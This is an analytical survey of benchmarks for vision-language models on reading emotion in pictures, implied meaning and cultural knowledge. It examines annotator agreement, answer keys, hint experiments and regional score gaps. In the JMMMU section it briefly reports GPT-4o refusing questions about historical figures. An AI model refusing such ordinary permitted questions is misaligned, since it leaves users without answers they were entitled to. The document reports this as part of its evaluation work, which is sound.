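In II-Bench, the students who labelled a picture also decided what it implies. The best person scored 98.2%, which suggests that most of the answers can be worked out, at least by someone who thinks as the students did. But an average person disagrees with the answer key on about one question in ten, and some of those disagreements are probably defensible readings, as with the princess and the frog. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that subjectivity can lead to different interpretations. A model that beat the average person might only be better at predicting the students' interpretations, as could happen with the crowd workers' answers in VQA.

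*A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy* (2026) starts from the intended meaning, which avoids the problem of choosing a reading afterwards. Visual metonymy is the use of associated things to evoke a concept that the picture doesn't show, such as familiar symbols of the theatre for acting. The researchers chose concepts, used language models to plan pictures that would evoke them, and wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions asking for the concept. Only viewers can settle whether the pictures convey the intended concepts.

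A model may also have found the answer in its training data or through a web search. Illustrators often explain their work when they post it, fans write about popular comics, and The New Yorker prints its finalist captions beside the cartoons. II-Bench's explanations have been public since 2024, so any later model could have trained on them. Zhang and Niu blocked the benchmark's own pages from their web searches but couldn't rule out other pages that discuss the same pictures.

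New pictures would solve this. The New Yorker publishes a new cartoon every week, so researchers could test each model only on contests that began after its training ended. Better answer options or a better grader wouldn't help, because a remembered explanation looks the same as a good interpretation.

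## Can models read emotion in a picture?

A question about the emotion in a picture can have several correct answers. In the cartoon of the elephant and the donkey sawing through their branch, the animals look cheerful, the drawing as a whole is gloomy, and a reader may feel amused or angry. A test therefore has to make clear which of these it asks about:

- what a person or animal in the picture seems to feel
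- what tone the picture has
- what the picture makes its viewers feel

*Context Based Emotion Recognition using EMOTIC Dataset* (Kosti, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) describes a photograph of an athlete who has just lost a match. The athlete looks sad, but a fan of the winning team may be happy to see the picture. The answer "sad" would be correct for the athlete but not for the fan, and many tests don't specify whose feelings the model should identify.

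### What a person in the picture seems to feel

The EMOTIC dataset has 23,571 images of people in everyday situations. Crowd workers saw each person marked by a red box, with the rest of the scene visible, and ticked whichever of 26 emotion categories applied, such as engagement, fatigue or yearning. They also rated from 1 to 10 how positive, how agitated and how much in control the person seemed. Each worker first had to pass a qualification test, and every batch of 20 pictures included two with known answers to catch careless workers.

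The scene often changes which emotion a person seems to feel. One boy's face suggests surprise when seen alone, but the whole photograph shows him blowing out candles at his birthday party, so he is probably happy and excited. In more than a quarter of cases, the person's face is partly hidden or too blurred to read.

Five workers labelled each person in the validation set, and their agreement was fairly low, with an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3. Much of the disagreement came from workers omitting categories that others ticked. For example, several workers ticked affection, happiness or pleasure for the same person, but not all of them ticked all three. Only about three workers labelled each person in the test set, so its answer key probably lacks many categories that other people would have ticked. A model gets no credit for naming one of these.

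### What tone a picture has

II-Bench, the test of implied meaning, labels every picture's tone as positive, neutral or negative. The annotators settled disagreements by consensus, so the final labels don't show how often they disagreed.

A newer test asks models to judge whether statements about a picture are correct, instead of choosing an emotion label. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MVEI & EmObserver* that a fixed list of emotions leaves out reasonable answers. Some of their statements are about whether the picture's overall effect is positive or negative. Others explain why it evokes a feeling or describe how a certain kind of viewer would react.

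Wu and colleagues had several models propose emotions for each picture and kept the ones with the most support. They turned these into correct statements and altered some to make incorrect ones. Five people then checked a sample, with a kappa of 0.61, and the researchers revised or discarded problematic statements, leaving 3,086. Because models proposed the emotions, the test may lack reactions that people have but the models didn't propose. Among the 32 models tested, larger or newer ones were not consistently better.

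The kappa of 0.61 is about twice EMOTIC's, probably because annotators can more easily agree that a suggested emotion is reasonable than pick the same one from a list of 26.

Questions about a picture's tone easily turn into questions about the viewer. *Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes* had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate pictures while pretending to be human subjects in a psychology experiment. The prompt asked how the subject would rate the image to measure how positive or negative it was, and how the subject felt to measure how calming or exciting it was. The paper found that the models could imitate average human ratings, but the two scales measure slightly different things.

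### What viewers feel

Viewers' emotional reactions differ more for paintings than for most pictures. *ArtEmis* (Achlioptas et al., 2021) collected reactions to 80,031 artworks from at least five people per artwork. Participants chose the emotion they felt most strongly from a list of eight, or "something else", and explained their choice by pointing to details in the work. A strong majority chose the same emotion for only 45.6% of the artworks, and 61% of the artworks drew at least one positive and one negative reaction.

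Other people then judged a sample of the explanations and considered 97.5% of them reasonable reactions that someone could have, although fewer than half of the artworks had a clear favourite reaction.

*WikiArt Emotions* (Mohammad and Kiritchenko, 2018) distinguishes the painter's intention, the feelings of the figures and the feelings of the observer, and studies the last. But annotators were told to mark every emotion that a work "brings to mind", and the paper's examples mix the figures' feelings with the observer's. A picture of a tyrant enjoying a feast, for instance, may bring to mind both his conceit and the viewer's disgust. About ten people labelled each of 4,105 works, and the researchers kept an emotion if at least 40% of a work's annotators had chosen it. For 823 works, or one in five, no emotion reached that threshold.

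For *MultiEmo-Bench*, Chen, Furusawa and colleagues (2026) told annotators to report their own feelings, not those of the people in the picture. Twenty crowd workers looked at each of 10,344 pictures and ticked any of eight emotions they felt. The pictures come from two older datasets, EmoSet and FI, whose annotators saw one suggested emotion and said whether they felt it. That method can confirm that a picture evokes fear, but it can't show whether more people would have chosen awe.

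The emotion with the most votes matched the old label for only 48.5% of the pictures. This figure overstates the problem, since the researchers chose about half of the pictures because at least one of three models had rejected the old label. But when a separate group of people judged 120 pictures where the labels differed, 57% of their answers favoured the new label and 30% the old one.

Chen and colleagues then had models rate from 0 to 100 how strongly people would feel each emotion. The table shows how often a model gave its highest rating to the emotion with the most votes, and how closely its ratings followed the votes for all eight emotions.

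| | Picked the top emotion | Correlation with the votes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.1% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.1% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 45.9% | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.6% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 43.2% | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.1% | 0.52 |
| Half of the viewers against the other half | – | 0.70 |

GPT-5 scored 51.1%, while a model that always answered "awe", the most common top emotion, would have scored about 20%. One person might not do much better than GPT-5. In just over half of the pictures, the top emotion got no more than ten of the 20 votes, so a single viewer would probably match it only about half of the time.

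The correlations, however, make the models look closer to people than they are. The human figure of 0.70 comes from comparing ten people with ten others, groups small enough for chance to affect their votes. The models were compared with all 20 people, whose combined votes are less affected by chance. In a separate check, the votes of 20 people had a correlation of 0.84 with those of 193 people. A model that predicted a large crowd's votes perfectly would therefore score about 0.84 here, well above GPT-4o's 0.63.

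GPT-5.1 picked the top emotion more often than GPT-4o but did worse on five of the eight measures of how well the models predicted the whole spread of votes. Chen and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.1 often rated every other emotion low once one seemed dominant. Doing so helps on a test that counts only the top emotion.

They also let GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 read one another's ratings and reasons before giving a final rating. GPT-5 fell to 47.0% and Claude rose only to 38.3%, so letting models confer does not necessarily improve their answers to questions about feelings.

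### Tests that combine the questions

Larger benchmarks for vision-language models often pool existing datasets. EmoBench-M (2025) has 6,226 questions from 13 of them. She, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AICA-Bench*, used 8,086 pictures from nine datasets, including EMOTIC, EmoSet and FI. Their emotion understanding task asks in some items what the people in a picture feel and in others what viewers would feel, and the main results combine both into one score. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest, 68.7 out of 100. GPT-4o scored 64.9, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best of the larger open models, scored 56.8. (The score is a weighted F1.)

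A combined score doesn't show which question a model does worse on. It also relies on labels from the older datasets, although people first removed emotionally ambiguous pictures.

AICA-Bench also has models explain why a picture evokes an emotion, and most do much better on this than on naming the emotion. LLaVA-1.6-13B scored 73.6 for its explanations and 41.8 for understanding. She and colleagues conclude that models infer emotions from what they know about language instead of perceiving them. They may be right, but the two scores aren't comparable, because the explanation task tells the model which emotion to explain. The researchers also turned ratings from 1 to 5 into percentages by dividing by five, so even the worst explanation scores 20.

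The error analysis is more informative. In 72% of the errors, the model misjudged the intensity of the feeling, for example by confusing amusement with contentment. The other 28% confused a positive emotion with a negative one. With four positive and four negative emotions to choose from, a model that picked wrong answers at random would confuse positive and negative 57% of the time. This comparison is rough because some of the nine datasets use other lists. If about a third of a strong model's answers are wrong and 28% of those confuse positive and negative, it makes that mistake in only about one answer in ten.

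### What happens when the prompt gives away the tone

The makers of II-Bench reached a harsher conclusion about models' grasp of tone. The evidence comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues gave 20 models hints:

1. Each model answered the II-Bench questions with an ordinary prompt.
2. It answered them again with an added line headed "Key words", which contained the picture's tone label, such as "negative".
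3. It answered them with the picture's domain on that line instead, such as "society" or "environment".
4. It answered them with the rhetorical device, such as "metaphor" or "contrast".

In *Can MLLMs Understand the Deep Implication Behind Chinese Images?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on 18 models with CII-Bench, II-Bench's Chinese counterpart. The table shows the average change from the ordinary prompt, in percentage points, and how many models improved.

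| Hint | II-Bench, average change | Models that improved | CII-Bench, average change | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | +1.1 | 16 of 20 | +0.7 | 12 of 18 |
| Domain | −0.2 | 7 of 20 | +0.4 | 11 of 18 |
| Rhetorical device | −0.3 | 5 of 20 | −1.1 | 5 of 18 |

Both papers infer that models misread the meaning of pictures because they don't understand the emotion in them well enough. Zhang and colleagues also give a simpler explanation, which weakens this inference. The answer options usually differ in tone, so a model that knows the tone can rule some of them out.

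This can help a model that hasn't understood anything. Suppose two of the six options are positive, two neutral and two negative. Someone who has never seen the picture has a one in six chance of guessing correctly. If they learn that the tone is negative, only two options remain, and their chance rises to one in two.

A hint about tone can also help a reader who reads emotion well. Someone looking at the elephant and the donkey may see that the animals are cheerful and sense that the scene is dark, but still hesitate between "the parties are destroying what supports them" and "rivals can enjoy working together". With the hint "negative", they can choose the first. The same group of students decided both the tone and the meaning of II-Bench's pictures, so the tone label reveals part of the answer.

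The small gain also counts against the papers' conclusion. On II-Bench, 1.1 points is about 16 questions out of 1,399. If models often failed because they misread the tone, a hint that always gave them the right tone should have helped more. But this doesn't prove that they read tone well. More than half of the pictures are neutral, and that hint may rule out fewer options. A model may also fail to use a single unexplained word.

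The domain and rhetoric hints lowered the average score on II-Bench, which helps rule out the explanation that an extra line in the prompt improves scores by itself. But this result fits both remaining explanations. The six options are usually about the same subject, so knowing the domain eliminates few of them, and the rhetoric hint adds little because "metaphor" describes most of the pictures.

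On CII-Bench, the domain hint helped almost as much as the tone hint. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 2.3 points with the domain hint and lost 0.6 with the tone hint. By the papers' reasoning, this would mean Claude understood the emotion in the pictures but couldn't tell what they were about, which is hard to believe. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost points with all three hints on both tests.

Three controls could separate poor emotional understanding from ruling out options:

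- **Ask for the tone first.** Each model would label the tone before seeing the question. If misread emotion is the problem, the hint should help mainly on pictures whose tone the model got wrong.
- **Give the hint without the picture.** Any gain would then come from the options alone. Zhang and colleagues had already tested three language models on CII-Bench without pictures, and they scored between 21.7% and 32.5%, so this would have been a small addition.
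- **Give all six options the same tone.** The hint could no longer rule anything out, so any remaining gain would have to come from a better reading of the picture.

Giving people the same hints would also help. If their scores rose by a point too, few would conclude that people lack emotional understanding.

Liu and colleagues also compared scores by tone. On II-Bench, 17 of the 20 models did best on positive pictures, whereas people did worst on them (84.7%, against 92.2% on negative ones). The researchers suggest that training data contain too many positive examples. But on CII-Bench, Zhang and colleagues found that models tended to do worst on positive pictures. Both studies tested several of the same models, so the difference probably comes more from the questions and pictures than from a general bias toward cheerful answers.

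### Do faces show what people feel?

Observers labeled the emotions in EMOTIC's photographs, and nobody asked the people pictured how they felt. Psychologists disagree about how well an observer can tell what someone feels.

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on whether facial movements reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But how people express a feeling varies greatly between cultures, situations and individuals, and the same facial movement can go with different feelings or with none, as when someone scowls while concentrating.

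If they are right, a high score on a face test shows that a model can predict what observers will say, not that it can tell what people feel. Better agreement among observers would not correct the answer key, because they can all make the same mistake.

Observers also often disagree. *EmoNet-Face* (2025), a benchmark with expert labels, reports an average weighted kappa of 0.20 between pairs of annotators. This is closer to chance-level agreement (0) than to full agreement (1), though the paper calls it moderate. In another part of the benchmark, annotators agreed more easily that an emotion was absent than that it was present.

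One reply from test-makers is that they only claim to measure appearances. Kosti and colleagues call their labels "apparent" emotions. Predicting how a photograph will look to others is useful in itself, for example when describing it to a blind person. This reply fails if a company cites the same score as evidence that its software can detect whether employees are unhappy.

Another reply is that a good test shows more than the face. Kosti and colleagues trained one small neural network on the person alone and another on the person and the whole scene, using the same training method. Adding the scene raised average precision, a measure of how well a model finds each emotion, from 22.4 to 27.4. For sadness, it rose from 6.2 to 19.7. These are weak results from old models, but they suggest that the surroundings contain information that faces and bodies lack.

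Modern models still depend heavily on faces. She et al. covered the faces in 500 pictures, keeping only those whose emotion people could still work out from the scene or the action. The models' F1 score fell by 11.1%. The researchers call this over-reliance on faces, but people would probably lose some accuracy too, and that loss would have to be measured before the models could be meaningfully compared with people.

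A test-maker can also take the label from the person concerned. *Seeing is Not Understanding* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws on 350 Reddit posts, each with a picture and text, and uses tags chosen by users to confirm whether a post was sad, happy, humorous or sarcastic. This avoids guessing from a face. But people choose tags for an audience, and humour and sarcasm are less feelings than ways of communicating. The method also works only for pictures that have such tags.

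Barrett and colleagues' objection matters much less when the question is what viewers feel, because viewers can report their own reactions. MultiEmo-Bench relies on such reports, but its results still depend on who the viewers are. Chen and colleagues collected all of their labels in English and warn that they may not apply to other cultures. One of their pictures shows frozen worms captioned "frozen ground cucumber", which is unlikely to amuse anyone who can't understand the caption.

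## Do models understand pictures from different cultures?

Test-makers can adapt a benchmark for another country by translating it or by having people there write new questions. A translated question keeps its original picture, so it tests whether a model can work in the new language. A question that local people write about a local picture can also test whether the model has local knowledge. A model may do well on one kind of question and badly on the other, so the most informative tests keep the two separate.

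### Translated and Japanese questions in one test

*JMMMU* (Onohara, Miyai and colleagues, 2024) combines both kinds of question in a Japanese version of MMMU. The researchers started with MMMU's 900 validation items and removed six subjects that they judged unfamiliar to Japanese people, including art, history and literature, which left 720 items in 24 subjects. GPT-4o drafted the translations, and 19 university students corrected them, replaced English words in the pictures with Japanese ones, and converted prices at 100 yen to the dollar to keep the arithmetic simple. The benchmark also includes 600 newly written items on Japanese art, Japanese heritage sites, Japanese history, and world history as taught in Japanese textbooks.

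| | Translated items, in English | Same items, in Japanese | Culture-specific items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.6% | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B (2024) | 45.1% | 38.5% | 43.0% |
| EvoVLM JP v2 (2024, trained on Japanese data) | 33.9% | 32.2% | 45.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 52.1% | 50.6% | 51.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 51.1% | 44.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 52.1% | 51.8% | 66.7% |
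| GPT-5.2 (2025) | – | 83.6% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | – | 85.4% | 95.0% |

Only the language changes between the first two columns, so the difference between them is a language gap. It averaged 4.3 points across the 19 models of 2024. Translation lowered the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only slightly. The two scored almost the same on the translated items, but GPT-4o led by 15.7 points on the culture-specific ones. Testing only the translations would have made the two models look equally good for Japanese users.

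The last two columns can't be compared in the same way. GPT-4o scored 15 points higher on the culture-specific items than on the translated ones, but the translated items include subjects such as maths and engineering, which models found hard. Comparing models with each other on the same items makes a culture gap easier to see.

Average scores can hide differences between languages. GPT-4o scored almost the same in both languages on the translated items, yet it answered 28.6% of the questions correctly in only one of them. In about 70% of the cases where it was right only in Japanese, it had written out its reasoning although the prompt told it to give just a letter, so some of its success in Japanese came from not following instructions.

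Onohara and colleagues also sorted GPT-4o's errors on the culture-specific items. In 53.8% of them, it read the picture correctly but lacked the knowledge to answer, as when it recognised Shuri Castle but didn't know the related facts. Another 30.8% were recognition errors, such as mistaking Sado Island for Ishigaki Island. Refusals made up 10.6%, mostly on questions about historical figures. The refusals don't show what GPT-4o knows about Japan, because it may well know who the person is.

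The culture-specific items also depend more on their pictures. Without the pictures, GPT-4o scored 35.5% on the culture-specific items and 40.3% on the translated ones. By the calculation used earlier for VMMU, the pictures account for about 75% of its above-chance score on the culture-specific items and about 42% on the translated ones. The students had kept the question text simple and avoided options that stood out.

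The two 2025 scores come from *JMMMU-Pro* (Baek, Aizawa and colleagues, 2025), which corrected two items and made the open questions multiple-choice. All the open questions were in the translated part, so the culture-specific scores are nearly comparable with those of 2024. Gemini 3 Pro missed about 30 of the 600 culture-specific items, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro had missed about 240. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored within two points of each other on the translated items but 9.5 points apart on the culture-specific ones, much as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a year earlier.

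Baek and colleagues then put each question inside its picture, as in MMMU-Pro. Gemini 3 Pro still scored 95.0% on the culture-specific items, but Heron-NVILA-Lite-15B, an open Japanese model, fell from 59.2% to 26.7%, the score expected from random guessing. Both formats required the same knowledge of Japan, so the new format caused the drop. Trouble reading Japanese text in images can't fully explain it, because Sarashina2.2-Vision-3B, another open Japanese model, transcribed the text about equally well and still scored 54.0%. Baek and colleagues conclude that a model must also interpret the text and the picture together.

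### Exams written in Korea and Vietnam

Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) built *KMMMU* without any MMMU items. They collected about 68,000 questions from Korean civil service exams, technical qualifications and academic olympiads, then removed every question that any of four vision-language models answered correctly, which left 3,466. The best open model scored 42.1% on these, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 52.4% on a harder subset of 627 that three more models had also missed. Because of the filtering, these scores don't indicate how a model would do on a typical Korean exam.

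In KMMMU, 300 items require knowledge specific to Korea, such as its laws, official standards, geography or history. The largest open model in the comparison, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 27.1% on these and 40.6% on the rest. The Korean items are concentrated in business, public administration and law, but comparing items within each discipline left the gap almost unchanged, at 13.4 points. HyperCLOVAX-SEED-Vision-3B, a small Korean model, did better on the Korean items (24.2%) than on the others (17.6%). Its score on the Korean items was within three points of that of Qwen3-VL-235B, which is nearly 80 times its size, though at these low scores some of its correct answers may have been guesses.

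To test whether the Korean language was the obstacle, Lee and colleagues translated 200 of the Korean-specific items into English and left the pictures unchanged. GPT-5's score fell from 42.5% in Korean to 29.0% in English, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell 18 points to 40.0%. Gemini answered 38 items correctly only in Korean and two only in English.

Translation can cause a model to make mistakes. Korean law defines small vehicles by engine size and passenger vehicles by number of seats. In one case, Qwen3-VL-235B read the table in the picture correctly, but in its reasoning it translated both Korean terms into the same English expression and then applied the wrong standard.

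The researchers conclude that the models lack local knowledge and have no great trouble with Korean. The experiment supports the claim about Korean well, but it is weaker evidence that the models lack local knowledge, because an English question about a Korean picture is also an awkward combination that no Korean test-taker would face.

*VMMU*, the Vietnamese exam benchmark by Dang and colleagues, mostly tests language and school subjects. Its questions cover maths, physics, chemistry, biology, geography, IQ puzzles and the driving test. Gemini 3 Pro scored 86.3% overall, with 94.6% on geography and 91.3% on driving, the two most local categories, and 72.1% on the IQ puzzles. Dang and colleagues left pictures of Vietnamese cultural scenes for future work, so a high VMMU score is not evidence that a model understands them.

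Most models also scored lower on VMMU after its questions were translated into English, though the drop was much smaller than on KMMMU. Across 210 questions with both text and pictures translated, five commercial models lost an average of 2.5 points, and one of the five improved. This fits the difference between the tests, since a legal term is more likely than a physics problem to lose its meaning in translation.

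### Photographs chosen by local people

Exams cover what schools and governments consider important. Two 2024 benchmarks instead use pictures of everyday life, such as food, clothing, festivals and buildings.

For *CVQA*, Romero, Lyu and colleagues (2024) recruited contributors who knew the place and spoke the local language fluently, about 89% of whom had lived in the country for more than 16 years. The contributors chose pictures, preferably their own photographs, and wrote up to three multiple-choice questions about each, with one correct answer and three wrong ones per question. Each question is written in both the local language and English, and a second contributor from the same group checked it.

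The result is 10,374 questions from 30 countries in 31 languages. The researchers grouped the questions by each pair of country and language, so Indonesia has separate sets in Indonesian, Javanese and Minangkabau. Many questions ask for a name, such as that of a dish. Others take more steps, such as finding the youngest member of a pop group and then naming the color of their shirt.

GPT-4o, the best model of 2024, scored 75.4% in English and 74.3% in the local languages. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, had a much wider gap, scoring 49.6% and 35.5%. It answered 40% of the Mongolian questions correctly when they were asked in English, but only 27.6% when they were asked in Mongolian, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. Telling the model which country the picture came from made little difference.

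Romero and colleagues also tested LLaVA without showing it the options, and its score in English fell to about 30%. They still took its answer from the same four options, by choosing the one to which the model assigned the highest probability, so LLaVA did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. They warn that models may be even less reliable in practice.

*Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (Awal, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) introduces CulturalVQA, which uses pictures from web pages about particular cultures. Annotators from 11 countries rejected about a fifth of the pictures as irrelevant or unfamiliar. For the rest, they wrote questions that people from their own culture would find easy and outsiders would find hard. The 2,378 questions have no answer options. One to five local people answered each question, and GPT-4 judged whether a model's reply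 matched their answers. GPT-4 agreed with human judges 73% to 79% of the time, depending on the model.

To get a human baseline, the researchers compared each person's answer with those of the other annotators from the same country. This table shows five of the 11 countries:

| | InternVL 1.5 (open) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 67.5% | 66.0% | 72.0% |
| Brazil | 52.5% | 66.4% | 76.4% |
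| Iran | 30.4% | 47.8% | 57.4% |
| Rwanda | 28.7% | 33.7% | 46.4% |
| Nigeria | 33.9% | 36.6% | 43.3% |

People scored 56.1% on the Rwandan questions, 61.8% on the Nigerian ones and more than 80% on the Iranian ones. GPT-4o's score was therefore much closer to the human score on the Rwandan questions than on the Iranian ones, although it scored higher on the Iranian ones. It trailed people by less than seven percentage points on the Canadian and US questions.

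Some countries' scores are based on few questions. The German scores of all nine models in the comparison are consistent with a set of only about 39 questions. With so few questions, chance would typically move a score by eight points. Romero and colleagues add that contributors in some countries wrote simpler questions than those in others, so comparing countries may be unfair even when the sets are large.

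### Seeing the beads and missing the crown

One CulturalVQA picture shows coral beads, and the question is what they are a sign of in Nigerian culture. The local answer is royalty.

- **Perception:** see that the objects are beads made of coral.
- **Knowledge:** Nigerians associate these beads with royalty.
- **Reasoning:** almost none, once the first two are in place.

GPT-4o answered "coral beads". It identified the object correctly, but the question was about what the beads mean. In Panofsky's terms, it stopped at the first level. The answer would be correct on a captioning test.

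The answer key is open to question, though. Awal and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper that the beads stand for wealth and heritage, so a model that answered "wealth" might be marked wrong for an answer their own explanation supports. Nigeria also has many peoples with different customs, which may be why Nigerians matched one another's answers only 61.8% of the time.

Another of GPT-4o's listed failures is a question asking what type of glass Turkish people use for the drink in the picture. The answer key says "slim-waisted glass", but GPT-4o answered "tulip glass". The researchers say it confused the glass with a beer glass. But English descriptions of Turkish tea often call the glass tulip-shaped, so GPT-4o may have meant the right glass and used an outsider's name for it.

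### One country in depth

A test of 30 countries has room for only a few hundred questions about each. PoVisLE, from *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), covers only Poland, with 2,366 questions about 1,117 pictures. Nearly 29% of the pictures come from the annotators' private collections, so models can't have been trained on them. The questions are about history, art, geography, customs and the Polish language, including dialects.

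| | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 71.5% | 66.8% | 65.9% | 65.6% |
| Art and entertainment | 60.4% | 54.1% | 57.5% | 51.4% |
| Culture and tradition | 75.0% | 74.2% | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| General image understanding | 86.6% | 82.1% | 78.6% | 84.5% |

(Random guessing would score 16.8%. Qwen and Gemma ran in their "thinking" mode.)

All 16 models in the study did best on general image understanding, which needs little knowledge of Poland. Thinking mode raised Qwen3.5-397B's score from 58.3% to 71.5%. The gain was nearly 20 points on both language and history questions but less than five on general image understanding. The model therefore contained a good deal of information about Poland that it did not use without thinking mode.

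PoVisLE deliberately tests language along with culture. A fifth of its questions are about Polish itself, and open answers must have correct spelling and capitalization. A model that correctly identifies the Warsaw Uprising but capitalizes the name, as an English speaker would, gets no credit. When the researchers translated the questions into English, Qwen3.5-397B lost about seven points, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B gained eight. Presumably, the smaller model handles English so much better than Polish that this outweighed anything lost in translation.

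Models can answer many of the multiple-choice items without seeing the question. When Kołos and colleagues removed the question and left only the picture and the options, six versions of the leading models still got between 40% and 56% right, even though they had to choose the correct option in every rotated order. Qwen3.5-397B dropped only from 65.9% to 56.0%. Often only one option suited the picture, so a model could find the answer by matching the options to the picture.

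### What Chinese pictures imply

These tests mostly require facts about a picture. CII-Bench, by Zhang and colleagues, instead tests implied meaning, as II-Bench does, but with pictures from the Chinese internet. The researchers filtered 17,695 pictures by the same steps as II-Bench's makers and kept 698, including comics, memes, posters and traditional paintings. Thirty undergraduates wrote 800 questions, again with six options each, so random guessing would score 16.7%. One question, about what the picture implies, is asked about every picture.

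In 2024 the best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, scored 64.4%, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored 54.1%. Three Chinese doctoral students averaged 78.2%, and the best of them scored 81.0%. Without the pictures, the language model DeepSeek-67B scored 27.1%, which Zhang and colleagues cite as proof that most questions need the image. But a smaller language model, Qwen2-7B, scored 32.5%, less than two points below Qwen-VL-Chat, the weakest model given the pictures.

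Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 80.9% on II-Bench, 27 points higher than on the Chinese test. People scored lower on the Chinese test too, by 12 points, so perhaps half of the difference comes from harder questions or less settled answers. The paper offers another explanation, that Chinese pictures carry deeper meanings than English ones, whose symbolism is more direct, but two sets of internet pictures are weak evidence for such a broad claim about two cultures.

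Traditional culture is one of CII-Bench's six subject areas. Only four of the 18 models tested scored lowest on it, and a fifth had its lowest score on both it and another area, although the paper reports that most models did worst on traditional culture. The four include the best open model and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 51.1% on traditional culture and about 60% on everyday life. More models did worst on pictures about everyday life than on traditional culture.

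| | Qwen2-VL-72B | Three doctoral students, average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday life | 61.7% | 81.0% | 19.3 |
| Society | 68.0% | 82.7% | 14.7 |
| Politics | 79.2% | 87.7% | 8.5 |
| Environment | 75.9% | 84.0% | 8.1 |
| Art | 61.2% | 67.7% | 6.5 |
| Traditional culture | 59.9% | 65.9% | 6.0 |

The students also found traditional culture the hardest, so the gap between them and the best model was smallest there. The gap was largest in everyday life, where a reader needs shared experience more than knowledge of classical painting. Three specialists in Chinese art would probably have scored higher than the students on the traditional pictures, which might have made the gap there much wider.

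Multiple-choice questions are a poor test of how well a model interprets a painting, so Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o describe 130 traditional paintings in its own words. GPT-4o then graded the descriptions against explanations written by people, covering each painting's subject, aesthetic character, brush and ink technique, cultural and historical background, and deeper meaning. The average grade was 2.71, which the researchers interpret to mean that the model saw the surface of the paintings but missed much of their cultural content.

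So GPT-4o was grading its own work. As a check, three doctoral students graded the same 130 descriptions, and the paper reports 98% consistency between them and GPT-4o. This supports GPT-4o's grades of its own descriptions, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o would grade other models' writing as fairly.

Interpreting a Chinese picture requires knowing its symbols, but a review of 100 of GPT-4o's multiple-choice errors attributes only 16% to missing cultural knowledge. In 36%, GPT-4o overlooked something in the picture, most often writing, and in 25% it chose an interpretation that went too far. On JMMMU's culture-specific items, by contrast, missing knowledge caused more than half of its errors.

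### Who speaks for a culture?

All of these tests use a country, or a country and a language, to represent a culture. Awal and colleagues acknowledge that this overlooks minorities and people who live abroad, and suggest that it partly explains why Nigerians and Rwandans disagreed so often. One of CulturalVQA's sample questions asks what an object is used for "in Africa", which groups more than 50 countries together. CVQA's division by language is finer, but Romero and colleagues note that cities and generations differ too. PoVisLE's weakest category is dialects and regional expressions, so a good score for a whole country may hide poor knowledge of its regions.

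The selection rules also favour distinctive customs. Annotators who have to write questions that are easy for insiders and hard for outsiders will tend to choose festivals, traditional dress and national dishes, although much of daily life in Lagos or Istanbul would be familiar to an outsider. One sample question in CulturalVQA asks what women are "obligated to wear", and another asks what the feather on a man's head means. Awal and colleagues checked their questions and found them largely free of stereotypes, and CVQA's instructions told contributors to avoid them. But harmless questions can still give a stereotyped picture of a country if nearly all of them are about its folklore.

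A related complaint is that naming a dish is trivia. More than half of CulturalVQA's questions begin with "what", which is also the most common question type in CVQA. Names do matter, since a model that can't identify a dish can't answer questions about when people eat it, and they are easier to score than meanings. But they are closer to Panofsky's second level than to his third. About 44% of CulturalVQA's questions are about rituals and traditions, where understanding counts for more, and the commercial models generally did better on these than on food and drink. Models apparently had more trouble with the many names of local dishes than with widely described customs.

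Most answer keys are the work of only a few people. Two linguists wrote most of PoVisLE, with help from 12 other people chosen to represent different regions. Kołos and colleagues warn that insiders may accept only the name they use themselves. Poles call the prefabricated apartment blocks of the socialist era *wielka płyta*, meaning "large panel", so a model that correctly answers "prefabricated housing" could be marked wrong. Annotators may also treat something as uniquely Polish when neighbouring countries have it too. The researchers responded by specifying the expected answer more strictly or offering answer options, which makes scoring more reliable but leaves less room for other valid descriptions.

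*CultureVLM* (2025) introduced a benchmark with 31,382 test questions covering 188 countries or regions, an average of about 167 questions each. ALM-bench, from 2024, covers 100 languages. These broad benchmarks can reveal places where a model does poorly, but their results for any one place are less certain than those of a test like PoVisLE.

### Are the gaps between regions closing?

Stronger models had smaller regional gaps even in 2024. Averaging CulturalVQA's scores for Canada and the United States, and those for Ethiopia, Nigeria and Rwanda, gives this comparison:

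| | North America | Africa | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 1.5 (open) | 69.4% | 29.8% | 39.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.5% | 37.2% | 28.2 |
| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | 63.8% | 38.1% | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% | 48.7% | 20.7 |

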